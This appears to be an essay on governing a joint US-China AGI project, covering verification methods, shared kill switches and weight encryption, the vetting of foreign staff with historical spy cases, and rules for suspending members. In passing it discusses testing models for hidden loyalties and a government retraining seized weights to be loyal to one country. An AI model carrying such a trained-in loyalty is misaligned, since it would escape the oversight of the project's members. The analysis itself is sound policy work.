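| Method | What it can find | How much it depends on an open society |
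|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Data centers above about 10 megawatts, unless well hidden | Little |
| Chip tracking | Missing chips | Little for imported chips, a lot for chips a closed state makes itself |
| Electricity records | Small hidden sites | A lot, because the power company has to be honest |
| Attested workloads | False claims about declared computers | Little, once the government admits the equipment |
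| Interviews | Lies and inconsistencies | A lot |
| Whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows | Most of all |

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these methods together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A channel for talks falls far short of allowing inspectors into each other's data centers.

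### Computers abroad and shared kill switches

Members that can't inspect one another's territory could put the project's computers in a third country. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a path to a neutral data center that several states could verify and that could run sensitive work while keeping the data safe from all of them. A purpose-built site there would have no military base nearby and no police files on its servers, so inspectors could look at everything without endangering anyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends separating AI data centers from military sites for the same reason.

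The host country's police could still enter the site. Spreading the computers across several countries would limit how much any one host could seize. If five countries each held a fifth of the computers, a host that seized its share would have 20 percent of the project's computing power, compared with the 50 percent that the United States would hold under Forethought's plan. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so even a fifth could be very useful to a host that also had the model's weights.

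Forethought's shared kill switches are meant for this situation, but a switch that sends a shutdown signal is of little use if the host cuts the cable first. Chips that stopped unless they regularly received fresh permission from several members would be safer, because cutting the cable would turn them off. A host with the chips in its hands could still try to remove the lock, and current chips would probably not withstand a determined state, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns. The other members would therefore want their own engineers on site, and would have to act before the host copied the weights to computers without a switch.

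These safeguards reduce the need for trust inside the project, but they don't reveal a secret data center in a member's own territory. They also matter more to a weak member than its votes do, since a kill switch would give China some protection against an American takeover. But only founders would have a kill switch, so China would have to open its AI program to inspection without getting any way to stop the United States from seizing the joint project, and it could reasonably refuse.

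### What democracies hide

Beijing could also object that the United States is open only about some things. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before admitting in 1988 that it existed, and the free press did not expose the program in time to help a foreign inspector. In a 1951 report on disarmament, the CIA warned that thorough inspections would expose American secrets along with Soviet ones, and recommended limiting the inspections.

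American AI companies are secretive too. A Chinese inspector can use permits and satellite images to find an American data center, but not to learn what it is training. The companies keep their best methods, and sometimes their best models, to themselves, while several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The United States is therefore much more open than China about where its computers are, but only slightly more open, or even less open, about what they are doing. The two countries' military and intelligence agencies may differ little in this respect, since *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that their use of AI will be dramatically harder to verify in any country.

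Smaller members would probably depend on larger members' spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each has an interest in catching the other. This fails if the two make a deal, and they might still report dishonestly or get the facts wrong. According to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. A board should therefore want evidence it can examine before punishing one member on another's word.

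Better technology will not necessarily make either side more willing to open up. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that the information states use to monitor an agreement can also give them a military advantage. Daley applies this to AI. Even a series of reports stating only that a data center complied could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyze them later with a better model. He proposes that, before negotiating, governments test how much each method reveals, and that the inspected side be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant met a similar need in 1987. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether anyone can build an equivalent for a data center that would hold up against a hostile state.

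## Vetting staff from rival authoritarian states

Engineers can see much of what satellites and sensors miss. If Chinese and American engineers trained the same model side by side, each government's engineers would probably notice an undeclared training run on the project's computers or an attempt to make the model favor one country. This is one of the main reasons to prefer a joint laboratory to a treaty with inspections. But the same engineers could copy the model weights or take the training methods home, so the project would have to decide whom to let in.

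### What a background check can establish

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) lists the questions that American national laboratories ask foreign scientists. Applicants with ties to China, Russia or another "country of risk" must disclose every job they held in the past ten years, all their degrees, patents and publications, and any other citizenship they have held. They must also report money they took from any such country's government in the past seven years, any service in its military or intelligence agencies, and immediate relatives who work for it. American agencies then search their own files for the applicant's name, and the search is valid for two years. For the most sensitive jobs at AI companies, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recommends also looking at financial weaknesses and foreign influence.

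Checks like these are fairly good at establishing who people are, where they have worked and who pays them, but they work less well for people who have spent their lives in a closed society. A reviewer can call a former supervisor in Toronto and expect an honest answer, but a Chinese security service that wanted to place an agent could get a real institute to confirm a job that never existed.

A background check also can only cover a person's life up to the day it is done. Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019, when even a perfect check might have found no reason to reject him. About three years later he began copying confidential files on Google's AI computing systems to a personal account, and he went on to found an AI company in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

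The risk of future coercion is even harder to detect. The American questionnaire asks whether an applicant's relatives work for the government, but not where they live. An engineer whose parents run a restaurant in Chengdu could truthfully answer no and still be easy to threaten. In January 2026, eleven US senators argued that vetting could not guard against such pressure, and that the national laboratories should therefore exclude Chinese citizens (New Kerala, *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*, 2026). They are right about the pressure, but citizenship is only a rough guide to who is exposed to it. An American citizen with parents in Chengdu is open to the same threat, while a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Vancouver is much less exposed.

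### The duty to help Chinese intelligence

People who regard every Chinese employee as a risk usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote in June 2026 that the law obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate on demand, wherever they live.

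It is unclear how far China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to help its intelligence services. Article 7 doesn't mention Chinese citizens abroad, and Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals. The stated penalty for obstructing intelligence work is only a warning or up to 15 days' detention, unless the conduct is also a crime. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, argued in 2018 that the law did not reach its foreign subsidiaries. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke replied that the wording matters little because a Chinese company has little practical way to refuse the government.

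Clarke's point seems right, and it makes the law less important to both sides of the argument. A government that can threaten an engineer's father doesn't need Article 7 to make the engineer cooperate, and repealing the article wouldn't make the father safer. Russian law obliges organizations to help the security service, the FSB, but lets it enlist individuals only with their consent. Hardly anyone would trust a Russian engineer more because of that. Democracies compel cooperation too. American law can force telephone and internet companies to hand over communications, though a company can contest the order before a judge. A project would learn more by asking what would happen to a particular employee and their family if the employee refused to cooperate.

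### Screening 300 people

A worked example with assumed numbers shows how much screening can do. Suppose the project employs 300 people from a rival state, and 2 percent of them, or six, are agents. Screening catches 80 percent of agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags about 5 agents and 15 innocent people, and misses about 1 agent. The chance that a flagged person is an agent is

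$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.8 \times 6}{0.8 \times 6 + 0.05 \times 294} \approx 25\%$$

Three out of four people the screening flags are innocent, even though it is quite accurate, because honest staff greatly outnumber agents. The screening is still useful, since only about 0.4 percent of the people it clears are agents, compared with 2 percent of everyone screened.

For most employers, a fivefold reduction would be excellent. An AGI project has the peculiar problem that one agent with a copy of the weights may be enough. If each of the six has an independent 20 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 74 percent. The project could make the screening stricter, at a price:

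| Screening | Agents caught | Innocent people flagged | Agents missed | Chance that at least one agent gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of agents, flags 5% of others | 4.8 | 14.7 | 1.2 | 74% |
| Catches 95% of agents, flags 20% of others | 5.7 | 58.8 | 0.3 | 26% |

The stricter version removes about one more agent and flags 44 more innocent people.

Neither version catches staff whom a government starts pressuring after they have passed. If the rival state turned one in 200 of the cleared staff each year, it would gain about 1.4 informers in the first year, more than the 1.2 agents the ordinary screening missed. After five years it would have about seven. Repeating the check would catch some of them, but someone acting under threat may leave no trace in bank records or travel history. The project might learn more by promising staff who report threats that they will keep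 their jobs and get help bringing their relatives out.

### What the mistakes cost

A mistaken security flag can ruin a career. Wen Ho Lee, an American scientist born in Taiwan, worked at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized for how the government had treated him.

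*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that many later prosecutions of Chinese researchers in the United States also collapsed. It cites a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The energy department's order adds to the problem by counting anyone born in China as a Chinese national unless they have become American, so a Canadian citizen who left Shanghai as a baby would face the extra questions.

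People who are wrongly flagged need to see the evidence against them to answer it, but counterintelligence officers rarely want to show it. California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, gives employees the right to request a copy of an outside investigator's report on them. According to Just Security, a specialist in economic espionage told a Senate committee that this right can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. A joint project would have to decide which government does this. If American agencies vetted everyone, Washington could decide who worked on AGI without needing any votes on the board. If all the members vetted staff together, China's representatives would find out what American intelligence knew about Chinese agents.

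Excluding everyone trained in China would rule out a large share of leading AI researchers. Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to figures from The Economist in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 percent of top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. These figures show where people studied, and some have since become citizens of other countries.

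Most leading researchers who come to the United States from China stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who had studied in China and worked at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 still at American institutions six years later. Ten had moved to Chinese ones, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. A project that drives away a brilliant engineer may therefore end up competing with a company that engineer founds or joins.

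Such losses would hurt the United States more than they once did. The flow of AI researchers into the country has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford figures reported by Fortune (2026), though more still arrive than leave. China also depends less on training abroad than it used to. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that over half of the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had never held a position outside China. Excluding Chinese researchers would therefore deprive the project of talent and do China little harm.

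### Klaus Fuchs and the British mission

The most damaging spy at Los Alamos came with the mission of an ally, Britain. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he joined British research on the atomic bomb and offered to help Soviet intelligence, and in 1942 he became a British citizen. He went to the United States at the end of 1943 with the British mission to the Manhattan Project and reached Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb.

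The American authorities had accepted Britain's assurance that its scientists were reliable. MI5, the British security service, had reports that Fuchs was a communist, but it discounted them, partly because one came from the Gestapo through a German consul. After the war MI5 reviewed him again and left him in place. Decoded Soviet messages eventually exposed him, and he confessed in January 1950.

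Forethought's plan would rely on much the same trust between allies, since founding members are chosen partly for their existing secrecy arrangements. An ally's clearance is only as reliable as the files behind it, and the ally has a reason to play down doubts about a scientist it badly wants to include. A joint project could require each government to share its files as well as its clearance decisions, at least for the few people who could access the model weights.

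Screening by nationality would not have helped much either. None of the known spies at Los Alamos was a Soviet citizen, and two of them, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, came from New York. A ban on people born in Germany would have stopped Fuchs, but it would also have excluded Hans Bethe, who led the division Fuchs worked in. Fuchs spied out of conviction, and a government with a popular cause can recruit people it has no power to threaten. China has less of this advantage today than the Soviet Union had in 1941, because far fewer foreigners admire its system. Money, resentment and fear of an American monopoly on AGI could still persuade some people to spy for it.

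### Officials on loan from their governments

The United Nations Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. But during the Cold War, the Soviet Union chose which of its citizens worked in the UN Secretariat. They usually came on fixed-term loan from a Soviet ministry to which they expected to return, and they had to hand over part of their UN salaries to their government. A US Senate committee reported in 1985 that about a quarter of the roughly 800 Soviet citizens on the staff were intelligence officers.

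That figure came from an adversary, but it shows how much the assumed 2 percent matters. If a quarter of the 300 people in the screening example were agents, the same checks would flag 60 of the agents, miss the other 15, and also flag 11 innocent people. The project would probably gain more from choosing its own staff than from any likely improvement in screening.

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official at the UN, lost his job there after he broke with his government. He had joined the Secretariat in 1977, and his supervisors thought well of his work. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from his Soviet government posts. The UN put him on leave and told him to stay out of the building. When his contract ended that December, the secretary-general did not renew it or give him a permanent post, on the grounds that he had been on loan from the Soviet government.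 The UN's staff tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice advised, by eleven votes to three, that the tribunal had made no error of law about the Charter.

Yakimetz put the organization ahead of his government, roughly as the Charter asks, and lost his job. Other Soviet staff almost certainly understood that the same could happen to them. An AGI project could instead hire staff directly on long contracts, promise that nobody would lose their job for breaking with a government, and arrange for staff to live permanently in the host country. The Soviet Union would probably have refused to send anyone on those terms, and China might too.

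Choosing staff who are independent of their home government also has a drawback if the project is meant to reassure that government. Chinese engineers would reassure Beijing only if they could tell it what they saw. The project would therefore have to let an engineer report that the Americans were breaking an agreed limit, but forbid the same engineer to explain how the model works. A background check can't show which of these an engineer would disclose.

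### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Since April 2025 American law has barred Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean citizens from the non-public parts of the nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, unless the government certifies to Congress that a visit serves national security. The law exempts permanent residents of the United States (PolicyRisk, *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors*). The other national laboratories still take many Chinese scientists. Cotton and Lee cite Energy Department figures of about 2,100 employees and 1,300 long-term research assignments in the 2025 fiscal year. In December 2025 Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory in Virginia, announced a longer vetting period for visitors from countries including China and Russia (Jefferson Lab, 2025).

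In August 2026, members of Congress proposed extending the ban to all the national laboratories, with a waiver where the benefits outweigh the risks, the Washington Free Beacon reports. The energy department resisted an earlier, similar proposal, telling AIP's FYI, a science policy news service, that the restriction would have "a significant impact" on the laboratories.

AI companies have tightened their own controls. OpenAI reportedly stepped up its vetting of staff in 2025 and confined knowledge of some sensitive projects to the people working on them. In May 2025 Anthropic described requiring two people to authorize access to model weights and limiting how fast data could leave its systems, but it did not claim that these measures would stop a sophisticated insider. Just Security recommends vetting people according to the harm they could do, with a simple search of official lists for most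 employees and the most rigorous scrutiny for the few who could move the weights or disable safeguards. RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could slow innovation and hurt small companies.

The American government can also override a company's choices. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to the letter quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the order on June 30. If a joint project kept its computers in the United States, a similar letter could cut off every other member overnight, Britain and Canada as well as China. The treaty would need to protect vetted staff's access from the host's export laws. Otherwise, as Just Security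 explains, even letting a Chinese engineer in California read controlled technical information would count as exporting it to China.

China is also restricting these people's travel and work abroad. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Some had to surrender their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Rules in force since July also restrict companies from sending technical staff to work in other countries, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes.

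In September China introduced border rules that let it stop citizens from leaving if they threaten national or industrial security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The News International's *China tightens exit restrictions for citizens to safeguard national technology security* (2026) reports that the rules also cover misconduct overseas. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) adds that the spouses and children of leading AI experts now need permission to travel too.

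If these controls last, Beijing would choose which Chinese engineers joined a joint project, much as Moscow chose Soviet officials at the UN, and it could keep the engineers' families at home. That would make them a greater risk than Chinese researchers who settled abroad years ago, but Beijing would be more likely to believe their reports.

### Ways to organize a mixed staff

A national quota can limit a country's staff or guarantee it a share of the jobs. Under the assumptions of the screening example, cutting the rival state's staff from 300 to 100 would lower the chance that an agent gets through from 74 to 36 percent, but would not reduce what that agent could take. A guaranteed share would assure Beijing of always having people inside the project, but they would need jobs that gave them access to important work. A hundred Chinese engineers could fill the quota by maintaining the payroll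 system, without such access.

Compartments limit what each person can take by giving teams only the information they need for their own work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, imposed them widely, but scientists at Los Alamos held regular meetings across divisions because they solved problems faster that way. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union, attended and learned about work beyond his own. Strict compartments would have limited what he learned, but probably also delayed the bomb. In a joint AGI project, they would also remove much of the visibility that the project is supposed to provide. A Chinese engineer who only prepared data could not tell whether another team was training the model to favor the United States.

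A two-person rule forbids anyone from taking a dangerous step alone, such as copying the weights or changing the goals the model is trained to pursue. If two agents remained among 280 cleared staff and the project paired people at random, the chance that a given pair contained both would be about one in 39,000. But agents would try to work the same shift, and a government with one agent inside would know which colleague to threaten next. Pairing people from rival states would make collusion much harder. It would also let each state see more of the other's work, because a Chinese engineer could not properly approve an American's change to the training data without understanding it. The rule could cause delays, since either partner could hold up the work. It also does nothing to protect knowledge that people carry in their heads.

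The CERN for AI blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues proposes two security tiers for research programs, based on how dangerous the results could be. Most lower-tier programs would run through networks of universities and companies, with partners' access depending on trust and security clearance. Upper-tier programs, such as cybersecurity research that could also help attackers, would almost always stay with in-house teams and involve very little outside collaboration. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but a rival state would see the harmless research and not the systems it fears. Qualified companies could also license the weights of some risky models, so vetting the laboratory's own staff would not be enough.

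Hiring nobody from rival states would prevent some theft but end the visibility that comes from working together. The project would still have to decide whom to exclude. When CERN, the physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024, it excluded people based on their employer instead of their passport. A project that excluded rival staff could still admit rival inspectors. The American law that keeps Chinese citizens out of the weapons laboratories, for example, makes an exception for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would learn less than employees about how to build AGI, but they would see only what happened during their visits.

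The best compromise may be to hire engineers from rival states mainly to check the work. They could monitor what the computers were running, test finished models for hidden loyalties, and share control over any copying of the weights, while separate teams developed the training methods. They would mostly learn whether the project was keeping its promises. But they would also discover the model's weaknesses, which could help a government attack it, and they would sometimes need to see the training methods to judge whether a test was valid.

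## Suspending or expelling a member

If an inspector finds an undeclared training run, or an engineer catches a colleague copying the model weights, the other members have to decide what to do about the government responsible. They can suspend it, which takes away some or all of its rights for a time, or expel it for good. Forethought's draft treaty provides for neither. It lists enforcement of the project's agreements among the major decisions but includes no penalties. The only status a government can lose under the treaty is good standing, which applies to countries outside the project. The members would therefore have to devise a punishment during a crisis, and the accused government would have a vote on it.

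### From the accusation to the return

The African Union has one of the more developed procedures for suspending a member. *In-Group We Trust, No More?* (Corda, 2026) describes the possible triggers: a coup, a takeover by mercenaries or rebels, or a government's refusal to leave office after losing a free and fair election. A council of 15 member states can then suspend the country. The rules are much vaguer about presidents who stay in power by changing the constitution, because Uganda and other states vetoed explicit wording on term limits.

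Even when a trigger is clear, people can disagree about what happened. According to ISS Africa's *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?*, the African Union has suspended every country that had a coup since 2003, except Chad. But Corda counts Burkina Faso in 2014 and Zimbabwe in 2017 among the unconstitutional changes of government that African organizations let pass. In Zimbabwe, the army put President Robert Mugabe under house arrest, he resigned a week later, and the African Union welcomed his resignation.

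Members of an AGI project would have similar arguments about technical facts. A member could describe a stolen copy of the weights as a backup, or claim that one forbidden training run was several small permitted ones. A standing panel of engineers would help by ruling on the facts before any government voted on the penalty. Allies of the accused member would then have to defend what it did, which is harder than saying that nobody can be sure what happened.

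The penalty can vary. *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, a draft paper by the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), explains that the African Union can bar a state from attending meetings, speaking, voting or having its citizens work for the organization, and can impose each of these penalties separately. Suspensions usually come with conditions for return, such as a timetable for elections, but the other members don't always insist on them. The Arab League suspended Syria in 2011 and readmitted it in 2023, although its government had not reformed.

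### How often it happens, and to whom

In an article for Good Authority, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 101 suspensions across more than 500 organizations between 1939 and 2022, or little more than one a year. Almost 70 percent followed political backsliding, which in their data includes coups, seriously flawed elections and large declines in democracy or human rights. Nearly 80 percent of the suspended states later returned, and only a handful of expulsions have been permanent.

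Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, peaked in 2013 and then declined until 2022, when the data end. Many countries became less democratic during the decline, so better behavior by governments does not explain it. Members may have become less willing to punish one another. The offenses may also have shifted from coups to rulers gradually taking over courts and newspapers, which leaves other governments without an obvious moment to act.

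States are less likely to face suspension if they have oil, a large economy or an alliance with a regional power. The United States has the world's largest economy, produces more oil than any other country, and is allied with most of the other founders in Forethought's plan. This record suggests that an AGI project would be less likely to suspend the United States than almost any other country.

Organizations with more democratic members are more likely to suspend a state for backsliding, but autocracies sometimes punish one another too. In *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) recall being surprised when the mostly autocratic Arab League suspended Libya and Syria in 2011 for violence against protesters. A mixed board might therefore be able to act against an authoritarian member, especially one that had made enemies among the other members.

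### Whether suspension restores democracy

In a draft paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas test what happens in countries that organizations suspend for backsliding. They found no effect on a country's level of democracy, the time until its next election or the chance of civil war. Human rights were worse in suspended countries, which the researchers think probably reflects a crisis that was already under way.

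That problem affects the other results as well. Organizations tend to suspend the governments that have done the most damage, so a suspension could help a little and still leave a country looking worse than its neighbors. The researchers also compared different countries instead of following each one over time, which makes a small effect harder to detect. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

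Suspension seems to hurt a country's reputation. It was associated with a drop of 2.7 points on a 100-point scale of political stability that investors use. The researchers found this harm only in the poorer half of countries, which does not include the United States, China or the Gulf monarchies.

Corda's published study is more encouraging, although it covers all sanctions meant to promote democracy in Africa from 1990 to 2021, not just suspensions. The odds of success were about four times higher when an African organization took part than when only outside powers, such as the United States and the European Union, did. She attributes this to governments finding it harder to dismiss criticism from their peers, who also let them back down without humiliation. The severity of the sanctions made no clear difference.

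Togo is her main example. When its president died in 2005, his son Faure Gnassingbé seized power, and West African governments and the African Union imposed sanctions. He stepped down within weeks, then ran in the election that followed and won. The sanctions restored the procedure for choosing a president but didn't change who ruled. The broader results are similar. Sanctions that included African organizations did better at improving political rights than those by groups of outside powers, though this advantage disappeared after 2014. They did no better at improving civil liberties.

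Corda also found that a government's odds of giving in were about a quarter as high if it voted closely with China and Russia at the UN. A suspended member of an AGI project might likewise hold out if it had a powerful ally, and China could hold out with little or no help.

Suspending a state could make it less likely to follow the group's norms. In *The psychological effects of state socialization*, Miller, Welch and Vonasch (2019) argue that states respect a group's norms partly because other members reward them socially for doing so. Removing a state cuts some of the ties through which other members influence it. Some governments also leave before other members can remove them. Greece's military rulers quit the Council of Europe in 1969 before a vote on their suspension, and the country returned in 1974, after they lost power.

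None of this is a strong reason to think that suspension would make an authoritarian member democratic. After the African Union suspended Madagascar over a coup in October 2025, DW's *Can African Union prevent military coups like in Madagascar?* (2025) reported that experts doubted such measures were more than symbolic. But the main purpose of suspension in an AGI project would be to keep a dangerous government away from the technology, and it could do that without changing the government.

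### Russia and Hungary

Three organizations responded very differently to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The day after the invasion, the Council of Europe, which promotes human rights and democracy, suspended Russia's right to take part. Its statute allows this if two-thirds of the votes cast are in favor and those votes come from a majority of all members. Russia announced its withdrawal on March 15, and the Council expelled it the next day. The expulsion also removed a check on the Russian government, because Russians soon lost the ability to take new abuses to the European Court of Human Rights. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, Russians had been the court's most frequent complainants.

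The Council of Europe had been much more lenient when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Its parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights that year. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017, and the assembly restored the delegation's full rights in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea. The members expelled Russia in 2022 despite losing its dues again, but only after it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

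Russia was only an observer at CERN, so CERN did not have to expel it. CERN declined to renew their five-year cooperation agreement when it expired in November 2024, and about 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. This came almost three years after Russia invaded Ukraine, but nobody had to prove an offense or win a vote against a member. An AGI project could similarly grant hosted access for one year at a time, so that a government would lose access unless its allies had the votes to extend it.

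Russia is still a member of ITER, the fusion project, whose founding agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Members contribute mostly by building parts of the reactor. In November 2022, nine months into the war in Ukraine, Russia shipped a magnet nine meters across from St. Petersburg to the building site in France. Replacing Russian parts would be slow and expensive, and fellow members such as China and India would be unlikely to vote Russia out even if they could.

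Hungary's case developed much more slowly. *International organizations enablers or impediments for authoritarian international law* recounts how Hungary changed its political and economic system to qualify for the European Union, and how the governing Fidesz party then dismantled its democracy from 2010. By 2020 V-Dem no longer counted Hungary as a democracy. The European Parliament had started proceedings in 2018 under Article 7 of the EU treaty, which allows the other governments to suspend a member's votes. But first, every government except the accused must agree that the member has seriously and persistently violated the EU's values. Poland's government was also facing proceedings, and for years the two governments promised to protect each other. Hungary still had its EU vote when it held its election in April 2026, more than seven years after the proceedings began.

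The EU got further by withholding money, because that takes only a qualified majority (15 of the 27 governments, if they represent 65 percent of the EU's population). But a member penalized this way keeps its veto, which it can trade for relief. In December 2022 the governments froze €6.3 billion meant for Hungary, less than the €7.5 billion the European Commission had proposed, and Hungary dropped its veto on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine as part of the same bargain. A year later, after Hungary changed its laws on judges, the Commission unblocked €10.2 billion of other funds, the day before a summit at which Hungary could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said that Hungary had met the conditions, but many members of the European Parliament thought the Commission had given in to blackmail.

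The rules explain much of the difference. A two-thirds majority could remove Russia from the Council of Europe, while one ally was enough to protect Hungary in the EU. Russia's invasion also began on a single day, whereas Hungary's democracy declined over a decade. But ITER shows that members also consider what they would lose by removing a member. The Council of Europe could do all of its work without Russia, and CERN could do most of its own. A joint AGI project would be more like ITER, because a member might own the data centers, make the chips or employ the engineers that the others needed.

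### What the other members could take back

A project could stop a member's votes, hosted access, profits and chip purchases within a day, and keep its engineers out of the buildings. None of this requires the member's cooperation.

The encrypted weights, which take six of the nine founders to unlock, are harder to deal with. If the founders expelled a member, they could encrypt the weights again with a new key and divide that key among the remaining eight. The expelled government's part of the old key would still work on any surviving copy encrypted with it, but only together with five other parts. This protects weights only in storage, because a model has to be decrypted on the computers that run it. A government that seized a working data center might not need anyone else's part.

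Expelling a member cannot recover copied weights, engineers' know-how or chips on the member's territory, although the other members could refuse to repair or replace the chips. The expelled member might use all of these in a rival project.

China, as a non-founder, would be fairly easy to suspend. It could lose the income from a very large investment and could seize little in return, whereas the United States could seize half of the project's computers. The members with the most power to misuse the project would therefore be the hardest to punish.

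### Counting votes for removal

The voting rule makes this inequality worse, because the other members' 48 percent can never reach the two-thirds needed to discipline the United States. The usual remedy, as in Article 7, is to stop the accused member from voting. The table shows the effect if China owns all 23 percent of the equity on sale to newcomers and the reserved 10 percent carries votes.

| Accused | Can it vote? | Votes needed | Who could reach that number |
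|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | 66.7 of 100 | Nobody |
| United States | No | 32 of 48 | China, with 9 more votes |
| China | Yes | 66.7 of 100 | The United States, with 14.7 more votes |
| China | No | 51.3 of 77 | The United States alone |

If the accused member cannot vote, the others can punish the United States, but only if China agrees. The United States can also expel China without anyone else's support. The founders' rule would prevent this, because the United States would need five allies. But China could still veto action against the United States, so an authoritarian government would help decide whether the United States had become too authoritarian.

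A separate rule for removals would be fairer. Each founder could have one vote, with none for the accused, and six of the remaining eight could suspend the United States. A high threshold would still be risky if the others were afraid of Washington. Suppose each of the eight has a 30 percent chance of refusing to act. The chance that at least six agree is

$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{8}\binom{8}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{8-k} \approx 55\%$$

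Requiring all eight would cut the chance to about 6 percent. The calculation treats the eight decisions as independent, but an American threat to withdraw military protection would frighten several governments at once, so the real chance of reaching six could be much lower.

Expelling one member also increases the other members' share of the vote. If China left and its votes disappeared, the American share would rise from 52 to about 68 percent, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The treaty could prevent this by continuing to require two-thirds of the original votes, however many members remained.

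### If the leading member turns authoritarian

If an American president ignored the courts, postponed elections and kept control of the army, that president would control 52 percent of the votes and half of the computers, which the other founders had granted to a democracy. This case is harder than that of a misbehaving newcomer, because the project would be more likely to collapse without the United States than to continue.

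Its allies would probably make concessions long before they tried to suspend it. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) reports one calculation that governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave international organizations. But the threats can work. After Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO in 2018, other members sped up their plans to spend more on defense. The paper also finds that organizations are more likely to die when a founding member leaves, which would make a similar threat against an AGI project believable.

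The other founders would have some power outside the voting rules. If any four of them withheld their parts of the encrypted weights, the remaining five could not decrypt a stored model. The Netherlands could stop supplying chip-making machines, and Japan and South Korea could hold back materials and memory chips. These measures would not require a vote or a finding that the United States had broken the treaty. They would work best before the United States had a large stock of chips and a model running in its own data centers.

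Forethought's draft also suggests a protection that doesn't depend on removing anyone: the limits on the AI's goals should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. An American dictator would need a two-thirds majority to change those limits lawfully. But the protection depends on how well the training works, and a government holding the weights could try to train the loyalty in later.

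### Triggers that nobody has to vote for

Members could avoid some of these pressures by agreeing on penalties before they knew who would face them. Suspension by default would make a ban on domestic repression more even-handed, and it would also suit other sudden, easily observed events. A member could lose hosted access immediately if it copied weights without permission, shut out inspectors or disconnected a monitoring device. A canceled national election or a coup could have the same consequence.

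Slow backsliding is harder to cover with such a rule. A treaty could use an outside measure such as V-Dem's electoral index and require a review if a founder's score fell below 0.5. But even two more declines like the one in 2025 would leave the American score at 0.54, above that threshold. V-Dem also publishes each year's scores the following spring, so a president who seized power in January might not affect the published score for over a year. A rule based on the speed of decline would react sooner but raise more false alarms.

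If a government could lose its votes because of an index, that index would also come under political pressure. A president could harass the experts who score the country or accuse them of working for a rival. Using several indices would help, and it would be better to treat a low score as a reason to open an inquiry than as proof of guilt.

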